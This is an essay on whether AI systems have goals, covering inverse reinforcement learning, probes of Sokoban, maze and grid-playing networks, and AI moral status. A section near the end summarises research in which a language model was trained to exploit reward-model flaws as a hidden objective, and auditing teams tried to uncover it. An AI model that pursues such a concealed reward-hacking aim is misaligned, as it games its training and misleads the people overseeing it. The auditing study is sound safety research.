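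The engineer can reply that people also pursue goals that don't help them maintain themselves. A hunger striker's goal, for example, conflicts with keeping her body going. A defender of self-maintenance can answer that she is still a living being, and that only living beings can have goals at all. But then self-maintenance is at most a condition on which things can have goals, not a test for particular goals.

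Suppose we also make the robot more like an organism, so that it loses everything it has learned if the power fails and replaces its worn wheels with new ones it makes from scrap. The difference between it and the rat now looks like one of degree. A defender who still excludes the robot has to say what it lacks. If the answer is that it doesn't produce all its own parts as cells do, the claim comes close to saying that only living things have goals because only living things are alive.

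Several of these claims can be tested. A tester can find out whether a system's efforts vary with its internal state, what interrupts them and what it will give up to reach a goal. Someone could also test McShea's suspicion that goal-direction works better with physical containment by comparing robots with and without it. But no experiment on a robot will settle whether a set point that a programmer chose can be the robot's own, or whether something must be at stake for a system before it can have a goal, because people who agree on every measurement could still disagree about what "own" and "goal" should mean.

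### What this means for moral status

The choice of definition could affect how people ought to treat machines. The philosopher John Basl, in *Machines as Moral Patients We Shouldn't Care About (Yet)*, distinguishes two kinds of interest. Psychological interests depend on attitudes, such as minding being in pain. A being that was conscious only of colours, and didn't care which colours it saw, would have no psychological interests. "Teleo" interests require only that a thing be organised towards ends. Acid is bad for a maple tree in this sense, though the tree presumably feels nothing.

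Basl argues that if trees have teleo interests, so do machines. Machines can have interests even though they exist for our use, since a field of corn also exists for our use and a drought is still bad for the corn. They can also have interests even if explaining their ends requires mentioning a designer. A parent may have shaped a child's choice of career, but a promotion still benefits the child. The comparison between trees and machines depends on Basl's view that natural selection gives trees their ends, as design gives machines theirs. A defender of self-maintenance could say that a tree's interests come from how it keeps itself alive, and so accept interests in trees while denying them to computers.

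Even if machines have such interests, Basl thinks they hardly ever matter in practice. People who have themselves sterilised frustrate an end of their own bodies but do nothing wrong. Similarly, he thinks scientists could grow and destroy a million trees to learn something important about the origins of plant life, if there were no other harm. So any legitimate psychological interest outweighs any number of teleo interests, and we may recycle our computers "with impunity". He says we have no evidence that current machines have psychological interests, or of what those would be. He was writing before chatbots could state preferences in fluent sentences, so we now have to decide whether such sentences are evidence.

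Leonard Dung considers whether agency could give a system moral status without feelings. His *Understanding Artificial Agency* describes agency along five dimensions: goal-directedness, autonomy, the ability to affect the world directly, planning, and acting for reasons. He says a system needs at least minimal goal-directedness to have interests that come from agency, but this isn't enough, because those interests might not matter to the system. Planning may add interests in the distant future, which could be part of what makes death bad, but these might not matter to the system either. Dung's most promising candidate is the ability to reflect on one's goals and endorse or reject them, because a being that does this takes an attitude of care towards them, though he doesn't commit to the view that this is sufficient. Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini go further and argue that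 some language model agents may already have wellbeing.

According to Dung, the dominant view is still that moral status depends on being able to have pleasant or unpleasant experiences. Butlin, in *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, asks what a state needs, besides being conscious, to feel good or bad. He proposes that it must pick out something that is happening or that the system imagines, such as touching a bruise or seeing a beautiful view. It must also motivate an action that amounts to evaluating that thing, such as stopping or seeking more of it. An animal that turns left at a junction purely from conditioning isn't evaluating the junction by doing so. Butlin suggests, more tentatively, that such a state feeds into further processing rather than causing action directly.

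Butlin rejects the claim that only self-maintaining things could have such states. Animals have good and bad experiences about events outside their bodies, including events related to reproduction. A non-living system could copy the internal processes behind these experiences, and he holds that conscious experience depends on such processes. Someone who thinks consciousness requires life will reject that view.

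By these conditions, being trained with rewards isn't enough for a system to have good or bad experiences. In ordinary model-free training, the reward arrives after the network has processed its input, and only adjusts the network's weights. The network therefore can't be using the reward to evaluate that input. AlphaGo's value network is a better candidate, because it scores possible future positions and the scores affect which moves the program makes, even in ordinary play, when there is no reward or learning. Some other game-playing programs directly output a value for each available action, and Butlin thinks these values are more like feelings of motivation than like pleasure or displeasure. His distinction resembles Berridge's between wanting and liking.

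We can apply the same conditions to the vacuum cleaner. If a low battery simply triggers a trip to the charger, the reading is like the junction that triggers a left turn. If the robot learns from reductions in its drive but chooses its actions from stored values, the rewards come too late to meet the conditions. But if it imagines several future states, scores each one by how far it would be from a full battery and uses the scores to choose a plan, those scores are candidates for states that feel good or bad. An engineer can tell from a robot's code which design it has, but not whether it is conscious.

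## Whether behaviour alone can show which goal a system has

Some utility function will fit whatever a robot does, which makes it hard for an engineer who cannot read its code to work out its goal by watching it. If a robot vacuum cleaner spins round twice and drives into a wall, it has maximised the function that gives 1 to exactly that sequence of movements and 0 to every other. A function of this kind also fits a program that picks its moves at random. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, accept that utility functions over whole histories of actions can trivially describe any behaviour.

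So "it maximises some utility function" rules out nothing, and saying that a system has a goal only means something if we restrict which functions count. We could allow only functions of the outcome, not of the actions that led to it. That excludes the reward for spinning, but if we describe the outcome in enough detail (the robot at this spot, facing this way, with this scratch), some function will again fit any behaviour. Section 2 describes a similar problem with how finely to specify the mouse's goal.

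### Good at simple goals

Xu and Rivera propose a different restriction, counting a policy as goal-directed if it is near-optimal for many reward functions, especially sparse ones, which reward only a few states or moves.

To measure this, they compare ways of generating a policy. One picks an action for each state at random. The others assign random rewards, either everywhere or in only a few places, and then find a near-optimal policy for those rewards. A policy's score is the probability that one of the reward-based methods produces it, divided by the probability that random choice does.

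For example, a robot in a row of three rooms can stay where it is or move to a neighbouring room. This gives 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 policies, so a policy chosen at random has a 1/12 probability of being any one of them. If one room is instead chosen at random and the robot is rewarded for every moment it spends there, only three policies can be optimal, one for each room, so each has probability 1/3 and a score of 4. A robot that moves back and forth between the left and middle rooms for ever scores 0, because that is never the best policy for a single rewarded room. A reward for moving would fit its behaviour, but the example considers only rewards for being in a particular room.

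Larger worlds have too many policies to count, so Xu and Rivera train a classifier on equal numbers of policies from the two methods. A policy's score is p/(1 − p), where p is the classifier's probability that the policy came from the reward-based method. In the three-room example, a perfect classifier would give each of the three optimal policies a p of 0.8, so their score would again be 0.8/0.2 = 4.

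The test used 10,000 random worlds, each with ten states and four actions. The best clue to whether a policy was reward-based was how often it stayed in the same state. Reward-based policies did this less, and they tended to pass through states that led to more other states. This makes sense because a system usually has to move between states to reach a rare reward.

The method did less well in Taxi, a simple game in which a program collects a passenger and drops them off. The classifiers could distinguish policies trained on sparse rewards from those trained on rewards everywhere. But when Xu and Rivera changed 70 to 80 of the actions in trained taxi policies, so that the taxis got stuck in loops, the scores stayed almost the same. They concluded that the classifiers might be measuring something else, such as how often a policy stays in place.

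They also fine-tuned copies of Llama-2-7B, a language model from Meta, on maths problems. Some copies learned from every token (a word or part of a word), and others from only one or ten random tokens, as a rough counterpart to sparse rewards. A classifier could use the copies' internal activity to tell them apart, even when they had trained on a different set of problems. This is evidence about how a model was trained, but a model that learned from one token at a time need not have more of a goal than one that learned from all of them.

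The proposal makes "has a goal" a claim that can be false, since a policy can score 0. But a high score doesn't identify the goal. If a policy is near-optimal for many reward functions, an observer who sees only the policy can't tell which of them is the goal.

### Working backwards from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, tries to infer a system's goal from its behaviour. The observer knows the environment, assumes that the system's policy is optimal, and looks for the reward functions that would make it optimal. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) restates Ng and Russell's theorem that these are the functions under which no other action, in any state, would have been worth more. The theorem turns the problem into linear inequalities that a computer can solve.

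A reward function that gives every state the same value fits any behaviour. If every state is worth 5 points, for example, the system gets the same total whatever it does, so every policy is optimal. More observations therefore can't rule out that the system is indifferent to everything. Amin and Singh deal with this by requiring a method to find the right reward function only for systems that aren't indifferent.

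Doubling all the rewards or adding a constant to them makes no difference either, as with the mouse's utilities in section 2. A more interesting case is reward shaping, which Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell described in 1999. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the formula as

new reward = old reward + γ × Φ(next state) − Φ(present state),

where γ is again the discount on later rewards, and Φ gives each state any number one likes. The new rewards can look very different from the old ones, but they rank all policies in the same order.

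For example, a robot in the hall gets 10 points for reaching its charger, which ends the run. It can go straight there or through the study, which takes one step longer. With γ = 0.9, the direct route is worth 10 and the detour 0.9 × 10 = 9. If Φ is 5 for the study and 0 for the hall and the charger, the direct route is still worth 10. On the detour, the robot now gets 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 for entering the study and 10 − 5 = 5 for the step from there to the charger, for a total of 4.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 9, as before. The deduction for leaving the study cancels the bonus for entering it, so the robot behaves just as it would without either, although someone who read the second set of rewards might think that the robot likes going into the study.

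Some ambiguities about a system's goal arise only because it has been observed in too few environments. Amin and Singh describe an agent in a maze that always takes the shortest path to a square x. It may care only about x, or it may also like a square y that lies on the way. An observer can find out by moving the walls. If the agent goes to y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4 steps away, then y is worth something to it.

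### The machine that always picks tea

All this assumes that the system chooses well, but people often don't, and many programs don't either. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what an observer can learn from behaviour without knowing how competent the system is. They divide the explanation of a policy into a reward function and a "planner" that turns the reward function into a policy. A planner can be excellent, biased or perverse.

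Take a machine that always picks tea when it can have tea or coffee. At least three explanations fit.

| What the machine likes | How it chooses | What it picks |
|---|---|---|
| tea | it picks what it likes most | tea |
| coffee | it picks what it likes least | tea |
| nothing | its wiring makes it pick tea | tea |

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner maps that reward function to that policy. The proof is short because a planner can ignore the reward function and simply produce the policy.

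Watching the machine in more situations doesn't show which explanation is right. Suppose it takes coffee when there is no tea, and water only when there is nothing else. An observer who thinks it chooses well might give tea 3 points, coffee 2 and water 1, and say that the machine picks the highest. Another observer can make each number negative and say that it picks the lowest. The two explanations predict the same choice from every possible menu, although in the second the machine likes water best. The third explanation can also cover the new situations if the machine has more wiring.

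Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't identify the goal either. They measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any planner and reward function that explain the behaviour together generate the policy, so a program for the policy can be hardly longer than the shortest explanation. A few more symbols turn that program into an explanation in which the system has no preferences, or one in which it prefers exactly what it does, which is the trivial utility function again. These empty explanations are therefore about as short as an explanation can be. The reversed explanation is also nearly as short as the original, since it adds only two minus signs.

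The result depends on the programming language, since someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation is a single symbol. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a reasonable language but can't define one exactly. They also argue, but don't prove, that the explanation people would accept is longer than the empty ones, because it has to specify how strong each human bias is. For instance, the last digits of people's social security numbers can affect how much they will pay for things, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. An empty explanation, such as that people like exactly what they do, has no biases to describe because it implies that people never make mistakes.

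Some of this is only relabelling. If the shortest program for the "wired" machine contains a list of values for the drinks and a routine that picks the drink with the highest value, the machine still has a goal, even if we call it wiring. If a machine reliably gets the drink that it "likes least", its behaviour is directed towards that drink, which is what "goal" has meant since section 1, and McDermott would probably say that someone had swapped the labels.

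The theorem causes more trouble when behaviour is mixed. The airline's rebooking assistant might offer the cheapest seat from Saturday to Thursday and an expensive one on Fridays. It may have the simple goal of finding cheap seats but misread Friday's fares, or it may have learned a more complicated goal that includes selling expensive seats on Fridays, and be pursuing it without error. Both explanations fit every booking, but the airline would have to fix a different thing in each case.

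### Choosing where to watch

Observers can learn more about a system's goal if they assume something about its competence. Amin and Singh assume that the system always chooses optimally, and they let an experimenter design its surroundings. The experimenter first offers the system outcomes in pairs, as in a knockout tournament, to find its most and least preferred outcomes. She then uses gambles to place the other outcomes between those two.

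With the tea machine, she could give tea a value of 1 and water a value of 0, then offer a choice between coffee for certain and an even chance of tea or water. If the machine takes the coffee, coffee is worth at least 0.5, and the next gamble can offer tea with a probability of 0.75. Each choice halves the remaining range. She can run such comparisons for many outcomes in the same experiment, so about 20 experiments would be enough to estimate the value of each of 100 outcomes to within 0.01. This is consistent with what we know about shaping, because Amin and Singh attach rewards only to states, which rules out a bonus for entering the study and a penalty for leaving it.

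Few experimenters can rearrange an environment so freely, so Amin and Singh also tried a maze of 100 squares in which they could only add or remove walls. One square was worth 10 points, five were worth 1 each, and the rest were worth nothing. When they used a single maze, even the best of more than a thousand combinations of maze and settings misjudged some square by more than 5 points on average.

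Choosing the machine's surroundings doesn't remove Armstrong and Mindermann's problem. A machine that likes water best but always picks the option it likes least would make the same choices in every gamble as a machine with the opposite preferences that always picks the option it likes most. The experiment therefore measures what the machine likes only if the machine chooses well.

Behaviour can still refute the combination of a goal and an assumption about competence. If the machine picks tea over coffee, coffee over water and water over tea, it can't both have a fixed ranking of the drinks and always choose the one it ranks higher. The observer has to give up one of these assumptions, but she can't tell from the choices which one is wrong.

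### When the assumption is wrong

Real systems never fit an assumption about competence perfectly, so it matters how wrong the assumption can be before an inference based on it fails. Skalse and Abate studied this for an observer with unlimited data. They call an inference correct if the inferred reward function has the same optimal policies as the true one.

If the observer assumes that the system always chooses optimally, any departure from optimal choice can make the inference wrong. A second assumption tolerates more error. It holds that better actions are more probable, according to the same exponential formula that described the clumsy mouse in section 2. The inference then remains correct as long as the real system takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. This allows for a good deal of random error, but not for the assistant that gets Fridays wrong nearly every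 time. A third common assumption, that the system balances reward against keeping its choices random, tolerates more error than the first and less than the second.

Skalse and Abate also used a stricter standard, which requires the inferred reward function to rank all policies correctly, not just identify the best. Inference based on the exponential assumption can meet this standard if the assumed value of β, which measures how reliably the system chooses, is wrong, but not if the assumption is wrong in any other way.

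Even under these assumptions, an observer can infer the wrong goal if she is wrong about how much the system discounts later rewards or about what its actions do. For example, if she thinks the left button brings tea when it brings coffee, she will conclude that a machine pressing it to get coffee prefers tea.

The effect of assuming the wrong discount is less obvious. Suppose tea is ready at once, coffee takes three minutes, and the machine picks tea. If delay doesn't reduce a drink's value to the machine, tea must be worth at least as much to it as coffee. If each minute's delay halves the value, coffee could be worth up to eight times as much as tea. An observer who wrongly assumes that delay doesn't matter might therefore expect the machine to choose tea when both drinks are ready, only to see it take coffee. Skalse and Abate found this sensitivity to the discount surprising, since researchers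 often choose the discount rather arbitrarily.

Their proofs concern exact agreement, and they expect a small error in the discount would usually do little harm. They also mention an exception that fits Xu and Rivera's preference for sparse rewards. If the observer knows that only a single move earns a reward, a wrong discount does not matter, because the best policy is to make that move whatever the discount.

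### Predicting behaviour in new conditions

Knowing a system's goal may not be enough to predict what it will do in new conditions, because its behaviour also depends on its beliefs. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) considers an AI that always picks the option it expects to work best, and whose expectations are correct in the conditions where people have observed it.

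Their main example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, which we can call A and B. Someone now wants to use it for patients who take another drug that holds their blood pressure at a certain level. In training, 40 per cent of patients had that blood pressure anyway. Treatment A always worked for them, and treatment B worked half the time. The other 60 per cent had a different blood pressure, so the observer doesn't know what the AI expects would happen to them at the new level. It may expect A to work for all of them and B for none, or the reverse. The advantage that it expects A to have over B is therefore somewhere between

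0.4 × 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.4 and 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 = 0.8.

Since this range includes zero, the observer can't rule out either treatment. If more than two-thirds of the training patients had had the right blood pressure, with the same success rates, the whole range would have been above zero, and she could have been sure that the AI would not choose B.

Bellot and colleagues prove that the range of possible decisions narrows if people have also observed the AI in other environments where its expectations are correct. The range can also narrow if the observer knows more about what causes what. But if the observer knows only that something about the patients has changed, and not how, they can't rule out any decision, however much earlier behaviour they have seen.

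These results assume that the observer knows what the AI is trying to achieve. If it is pursuing something else, and she has no idea how that relates to the patients' health, the range runs from −1 to 1. If she knows that the AI's own measure counts at least 90 per cent of the successful treatments as successes, the range narrows to −0.64 to 0.82. A rough idea of the goal therefore helps, but the observer has to get it from something other than the behaviour.

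### What we know about people and not about programs

People work out one another's goals every day, and they often agree about what those goals are. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about what others are likely to want and which mistakes they are likely to make, since nobody could have learned these from observation alone. But the agreement is far from complete. In one study Armstrong and Mindermann cite, Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and people also disagree about which choice is rational in gambles like Allais's.

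Shared biology probably explains some of the agreement. When a thirsty man picks up a cup of tea, we know what thirst is like and how easy it is to pick up the wrong cup. Shared biology also helps us interpret animals, though less. Rats need salt, as we do, so experimenters could expect rats that were short of salt to find a salt solution more attractive. We can also reject the reversed explanation for most animals' eating and drinking, because an animal that reliably chose what was worst for it would soon die.

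A program doesn't get thirsty, and people don't grow up making the same mistakes it makes. If the rebooking assistant misreads Friday's fares because of a stray comma in a file, an observer who is used to people may think it is trying to make a sale. Language models may share some of our patterns of choice and error because they learned from human writing, but they can describe thirst very well without ever being thirsty.

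Knowing how a system was trained partly helps to identify its goal. Training would not have produced a chess program that reliably picked its worst moves, so we can dismiss the idea that a strong program has the goal of losing and keeps failing. But this shows only that the program is good at earning reward in situations like those it trained on. The CoinRun network was good at that too, and we could not tell from its training whether it would go for the coin or the wall.

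### What would settle it

The three explanations of the tea machine are easy to tell apart once someone opens it. If the only relevant instruction is "press the tea button", the machine is wired. If it contains a list that gives tea 3 points and coffee 1, and a routine that picks the drink with the highest number, it is choosing tea for its value. The tester can check this by swapping the two numbers, which should make the machine pick coffee.

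A list that gives coffee 3 points and tea 1, with a routine that picks the *lowest* number, is harder to interpret. By itself, it could mean that the numbers measure liking and the routine is faulty, or that the numbers measure dislike. Other parts of the program may show which is right. If the machine also orders its own supplies, and orders the most of whatever has the highest number, then that part of the program treats a high number as good, and the routine that picks the drink is probably faulty. If it orders mostly tea, the numbers probably measure dislike.

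The airline could investigate the Friday fares in a similar way. Its training records might show that the assistant was rewarded more for selling expensive seats on Fridays, or that the training data never included Friday's fares in their present format. Testing separately whether the assistant can read those fares would help to distinguish a lack of skill from a different goal. Engineers could also trace how the assistant processes a Friday fare and find where it ranks the wrong seat above the cheap one. This is much harder than opening the tea machine, because a trained network has no readable list of goals, and researchers must first find out whether anything inside it serves the same function.

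## Whether a goal can be found inside a trained network

A trained network's weights are numbers that stay fixed once training ends, while its activations are the numbers it computes from a particular input, layer by layer, to produce an output. If a network represents a goal while it acts, the goal should show up in its activations. The activations are unlabelled, so researchers have to find out what they represent.

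### How a probe works

The usual tool is a probe, a small model trained to read a piece of information from a network's activations. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) used probes to investigate whether a network had learned to plan despite its model-free training. The network plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8-by-8 grid. The player can't pull a box, so one push into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable.

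Each layer they studied has 32 activations for every square of the board. One of their probes uses these to predict whether the player will next push a box on that square up, down, left or right, or will never push it. The probe has 32 weights for each of the five answers, 160 in all. For each answer, it multiplies each activation by the matching weight and adds up the results. It then picks the answer with the highest total. The researchers trained the probe on 3,000 recorded games, where they could look up which way each box eventually went, and tested it on 1,000 others.

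A probe may succeed because it computes the answer itself. To check, Bush and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on the board instead of the activations. It did far worse, so the network had already done most of the computation. When they drew the probe's answers on the board as arrows, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes became more accurate when the network had to wait five steps before its first move.

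A network can contain information that it doesn't use. A mechanic can tell from worn tyres that a driver brakes hard, but replacing them won't make the driver brake more gently. To find out whether a network uses a piece of information, researchers change the activations that encode it and check whether the network's behaviour changes to match.

Bush and colleagues did this in levels with a short and a long route. They added the probe's 32 weights for "never" to the activations of squares on the short route, so that the probe would output "never" there. At the start of the long route, they added the weights for the direction that led along it. Depending on the layer, the network then solved the level by the long route 90 to 99 per cent of the time when the edit concerned the player's path, and 56 to 81 per cent when it concerned a box's path. Adding random numbers of similar size produced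 the long route 4 to 34 per cent of the time.

### What would count as a goal

These edits are strong evidence that the network represents a plan and uses it. But a plan is a way of reaching a goal, and finding one doesn't show that the network also represents the goal. A car's route planner, for example, stores the destination separately from the route. It would be reasonable to call something inside a network a goal if it resembled the destination entry in five ways:

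- Researchers can read it reliably, including in cases on which they didn't train the probe.
- Changing it changes what the system does in a way that fits. A new address should produce a route to that address, not just a worse route.
- It works across situations, as the destination entry does from any starting point and when a road is closed.
- It can differ from the facts. The entry specifies where the car should end up while the car is still somewhere else.
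- It marks the outcome as one to bring about.

The last condition is the easiest to overlook. The planner also stores the position of every petrol station. Anyone can read these positions, and they can be used for any journey and can be wrong. If someone moves a station on the map, a driver who needs petrol will get a different route. Yet reaching all those stations isn't the planner's goal.

The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe illustrated the difference in 1957 with a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If both lists include "butter" but the man has bought margarine, the shopper should change what is in his basket, while the detective should change his list. A probe that detects "butter" in a network's activations doesn't show whether the network represents butter as a goal, like the shopper's list, or as a record, like the detective's.

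### From plans to targets

Later work on Sokoban comes closer to meeting the last condition. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) found a plan that predicted a network's actions about 50 steps ahead. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) then worked out much of how the network makes its plans.

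The network stores its routes in "path channels", grids of activations that correspond to the board. Each channel stands for a direction, and a high number on a square means a box there will go that way. Routes grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Obstacles produce negative numbers that spread back along a blocked route and erase it, and when two routes compete, the stronger one suppresses the other. When the researchers stopped the 59 path channels from carrying information from one step to the next, the network's success rate fell by 57.6 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent when they did the same to the other 37 channels.

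Editing the channels for the player's own movement changed its action as intended 53 per cent of the time, compared with 21 per cent for editing with a probe. Taufeeque and colleagues say this is because probes also give weight to activations that merely accompany the plan.

They conclude that the network is a mesa-optimizer, meaning a trained system that pursues goals through its own internal reasoning. This conclusion has some support, because the network treats targets as good places for a route to end and obstacles as bad ones, which a map alone wouldn't do. However, the edits described here changed the routes, not what the network was trying to do with the boxes. An edit that made the network push the boxes somewhere else, while it still registered where the targets were, would be stronger evidence.

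The network usually takes the shorter route because that route connects a box to a target sooner. The researchers used this to make it take the longer of two routes. Training took off 0.1 points for every step, but the network's path channels don't record a route's length. An observer could correctly predict that the network will take short routes even though it contains no entry for that aim, as with the chess program that brings its queen out early.

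### The cheese and the corner

In an earlier study, *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) looked for a goal itself in one of the maze networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained with the cheese always near the top right corner. In about 5,000 new mazes where the network had to choose between the cheese and the corner, it reached the cheese 71 per cent of the time. Using only three distances, such as the number of steps to the cheese from the point where the two routes split, they could predict with 82 per cent accuracy whether the network would reach the cheese. They conclude that the network has more than one goal, and that the maze influences which one it pursues.

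About halfway through the network, they found 11 channels, out of 128, with high activations at the position of the cheese. They replaced these channels' activations with ones from another maze. This changed the network's most likely move at the fork in 40 per cent of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11 per cent when it was in the same place. Raising a single activation out of 32,768 often drew the network to the matching part of the maze, though this worked less well for places far from its usual path to the corner. Real cheese attracted the network more strongly than any of the edits.

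Mini and colleagues call these channels goal representations. But we would expect the same results if the channels only recorded where the cheese is and the rest of the network headed for it. Editing the channels would then change the recorded location of the cheese, not the network's goal.

Another of their experiments supports this more modest interpretation. They recorded the network's activations in a maze with cheese and in the same maze without it, and calculated the difference. When they subtracted this difference while the network was running, it often ignored the cheese, and it usually behaved as it did when they hid the cheese. The edit had probably stopped the network from detecting the cheese, without changing how it responds to cheese it does detect.

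They also found an edit that drew the network more strongly to the top right corner, and suggest that it raised the corner's priority. That would be closer to changing a goal. However, they derived the edit by comparing a maze that had an open path to the extreme corner with one that didn't, so the edit may have given the network false information that the path was open.

### A language model in a grid

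In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) combined tests of a language model's behaviour with probes of its activations. They used GPT-OSS-20B, which OpenAI released for anyone to download, so researchers can record and edit its activations. The model received a whole grid as text, with "A" for its position, "G" for the goal and "#" for a wall. It was prompted to reach the goal in as few steps as possible, and it chose one move at a time.

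Since the whole grid is visible, a standard algorithm can find the shortest routes and check each move against them. The researchers used 300 grids, from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, with ten runs on each. The share of optimal moves fell from 97 per cent on the smallest grids to 79 per cent on the largest, and from 100 per cent without walls to 67 per cent in the densest mazes. So failure on a hard grid may come from a lack of skill and is weak evidence that the model has no goal.

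They then changed the grids in ways that shouldn't matter to a system trying to reach G. They mirrored the grids, rotated them by 90 degrees, flipped them along a diagonal, and swapped the start with the goal. None of these changes significantly affected the model's performance. If the model had relied on a habit of moving up and to the right, for example, rotating the grids should have hurt its performance.

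The researchers also added a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal in every run. When they removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the useless key in 17 per cent of runs. About 97 per cent of its moves were still optimal, but 75 per cent of the non-optimal ones went towards the key. In other grids, where two routes were equally short but only one had a useless key on it, the model picked up the key in 67 per cent of runs.

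Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model learned from its training data to associate keys with progress in games. This is plausible, but the prompt may also explain the result. Even when there was no door, the researchers told the model how keys and doors work and stressed that it must pick up the key before it can open a door. The model could have gone for the key because it wrongly assumed that it needed one to reach G. In that case, it had a false belief about the means and no separate goal of having keys. The researchers could test this by removing the explanation from the prompt. To judge how surprising the 75 per cent is, they would also need to know how often a wrong move goes towards the key by chance.

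### The model's map and plan

In the second part of the study, the researchers recorded activations just before the model began writing out its reasoning and just after it finished. They gave a probe these activations and the coordinates of a square, and the probe classified what the square contained, such as a wall, an open space, the model or the goal. They repeated this for every square to map the grid as the model apparently represented it.

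On 11-by-11 grids, a linear probe, which only adds up weighted activations as the Sokoban probe did, got 39 per cent of squares right. A probe with an extra layer, which can respond to combinations of activations, got 76 per cent. Its predicted positions for the model and the goal were less than two squares off on average, even on the largest grids, but it was much worse at finding walls. Accuracy in reading the map also fell from 75 to 60 per cent once the model had reasoned.

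Another probe tried to read the model's next ten moves all at once.

| What the probe predicted correctly | Before reasoning | After reasoning | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first move | 41.5% | 66.5% | 25% |
| All of the first five moves | 7.3% | lower than before reasoning | 0.1% |

Arghal and colleagues think that reasoning shifts the information in the model's activations from the layout and a longer plan towards the next move. The first-move result fits this well. The evidence for a longer plan is weaker because the comparison is with random guessing, which would get five moves in a row right only about 0.1 per cent of the time. Moves along a route often repeat, so guessing the same direction every time would do better than that.

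The researchers used the decoded maps to check whether the model's mistakes made sense given its internal representation of the grid. On average, 58 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded map. The researchers take this as evidence that many of the failures came from a poor map rather than a lack of goal-directedness. But some of the matches must be coincidences, since two of the four directions are often equally good when there are few walls. The model's moves also fitted the real grid (87 per cent) better than the decoded map (83 per cent), so the model must have used information about the grid that the probe missed.

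The researchers could not show that the model uses the information the probes read. They copied in activations from a run in which the goal or the model was in a different position, and checked whether the model's move changed. The move never changed in 456 runs when they replaced activations in one layer at a time, but it always changed when they replaced them in all layers at once. However, replacing every layer's activations for the text of the grid is close to showing the model a different grid, and replacing them all just before the answer also copies the answer from the other run.

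By the five conditions above, researchers can read the goal's position from the model's activations on grids of many sizes, though not precisely. The decoded position can also be wrong. But it is unclear whether the model uses this information, and researchers have not yet found anything in the activations that marks the goal square as the place to reach. Because "G" stood for the goal in every grid and the prompt always told the model to go there, a probe that finds the square could be detecting either where the G is or where the model is supposed to go. The best evidence that the model had the goal of reaching G is still that it kept going there when the grids changed.

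### A hidden objective

In the grids, the researchers knew what the model was supposed to do. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tested whether investigators could find an objective that they hadn't been told about. They trained a language model on documents describing flaws in reward models, which are programs that score a chatbot's answers during training. They then trained it to exploit some of those flaws. The model also exploited flaws that appeared only in the documents, which suggests that it had learned a general aim of doing whatever reward models score highly.

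Four teams then investigated the model without knowing how it had been trained, and three found the objective. Those three had access to the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only converse with the model. The teams' methods included searching the training data and writing prompts to make the model reveal what it normally wouldn't. They also used sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to break another network's activations down into many separate features. Researchers can try to label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it.

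This test was realistic in one important way, in that the organizers knew the answer and the teams didn't. But it doesn't show how much looking inside the network contributed, because the successful teams could also find documents in the training data that described the flaws. An objective that arose by accident might leave no such documents.

A feature inside a network may represent facts the model knows rather than a goal it has. Suppose a team finds a feature that responds to descriptions of flaws in reward models. A model that knew about the flaws but had no tendency to exploit them could have the same feature. The team can use the feature to decide what to investigate, then check whether the model exploits the flaws and whether suppressing the feature makes it stop.

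### Thoughts as a list of sentences

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers has the more ambitious aim of explaining AI systems in terms of propositional attitudes. A proposition is something that is true or false, such as that a flight is full. Attitudes to it include believing it, wanting it to be true and thinking it likely. The main challenge he sets is "thought logging". A thought logger would take a description of a system's computations, perhaps with facts about its surroundings, and list as many of the system's attitudes as possible as they change over time.

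A log for the airline's rebooking assistant might contain these entries: "believes that the Friday flight is full; thinks it likely that Saturday's has seats; wants the passenger to have a seat." Chalmers suggests that an extended log could also list the internal mechanism responsible for each attitude. He acknowledges that this is a hard research programme, and that even for people we have only piecemeal methods of identifying attitudes, based mostly on behaviour.

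A log like this would be more useful than a list of the concepts active in a network. If "passenger", "seat" and "Friday" are all active, we still don't know whether the assistant believes that the passenger has a seat on Friday or wants the passenger to have one. If it believes the passenger has a seat, it will probably stop looking for one, but if it wants the passenger to have a seat, it will keep looking.

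A network may represent the parts of a proposition without representing how they fit together. "Ann gave up her seat for Bob" and "Bob gave up his seat for Ann" have the same parts but differ in who gave up the seat. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that neural networks of the time had no good way to represent such structure. Probes can make this problem harder to spot by combining the parts themselves. Arghal and colleagues' map probe, for instance, was given a square's coordinates separately and combined them with the activations. Its success shows that the activations contained the information, but not that the model represented "the goal is in row 3, column 4" as a unit.

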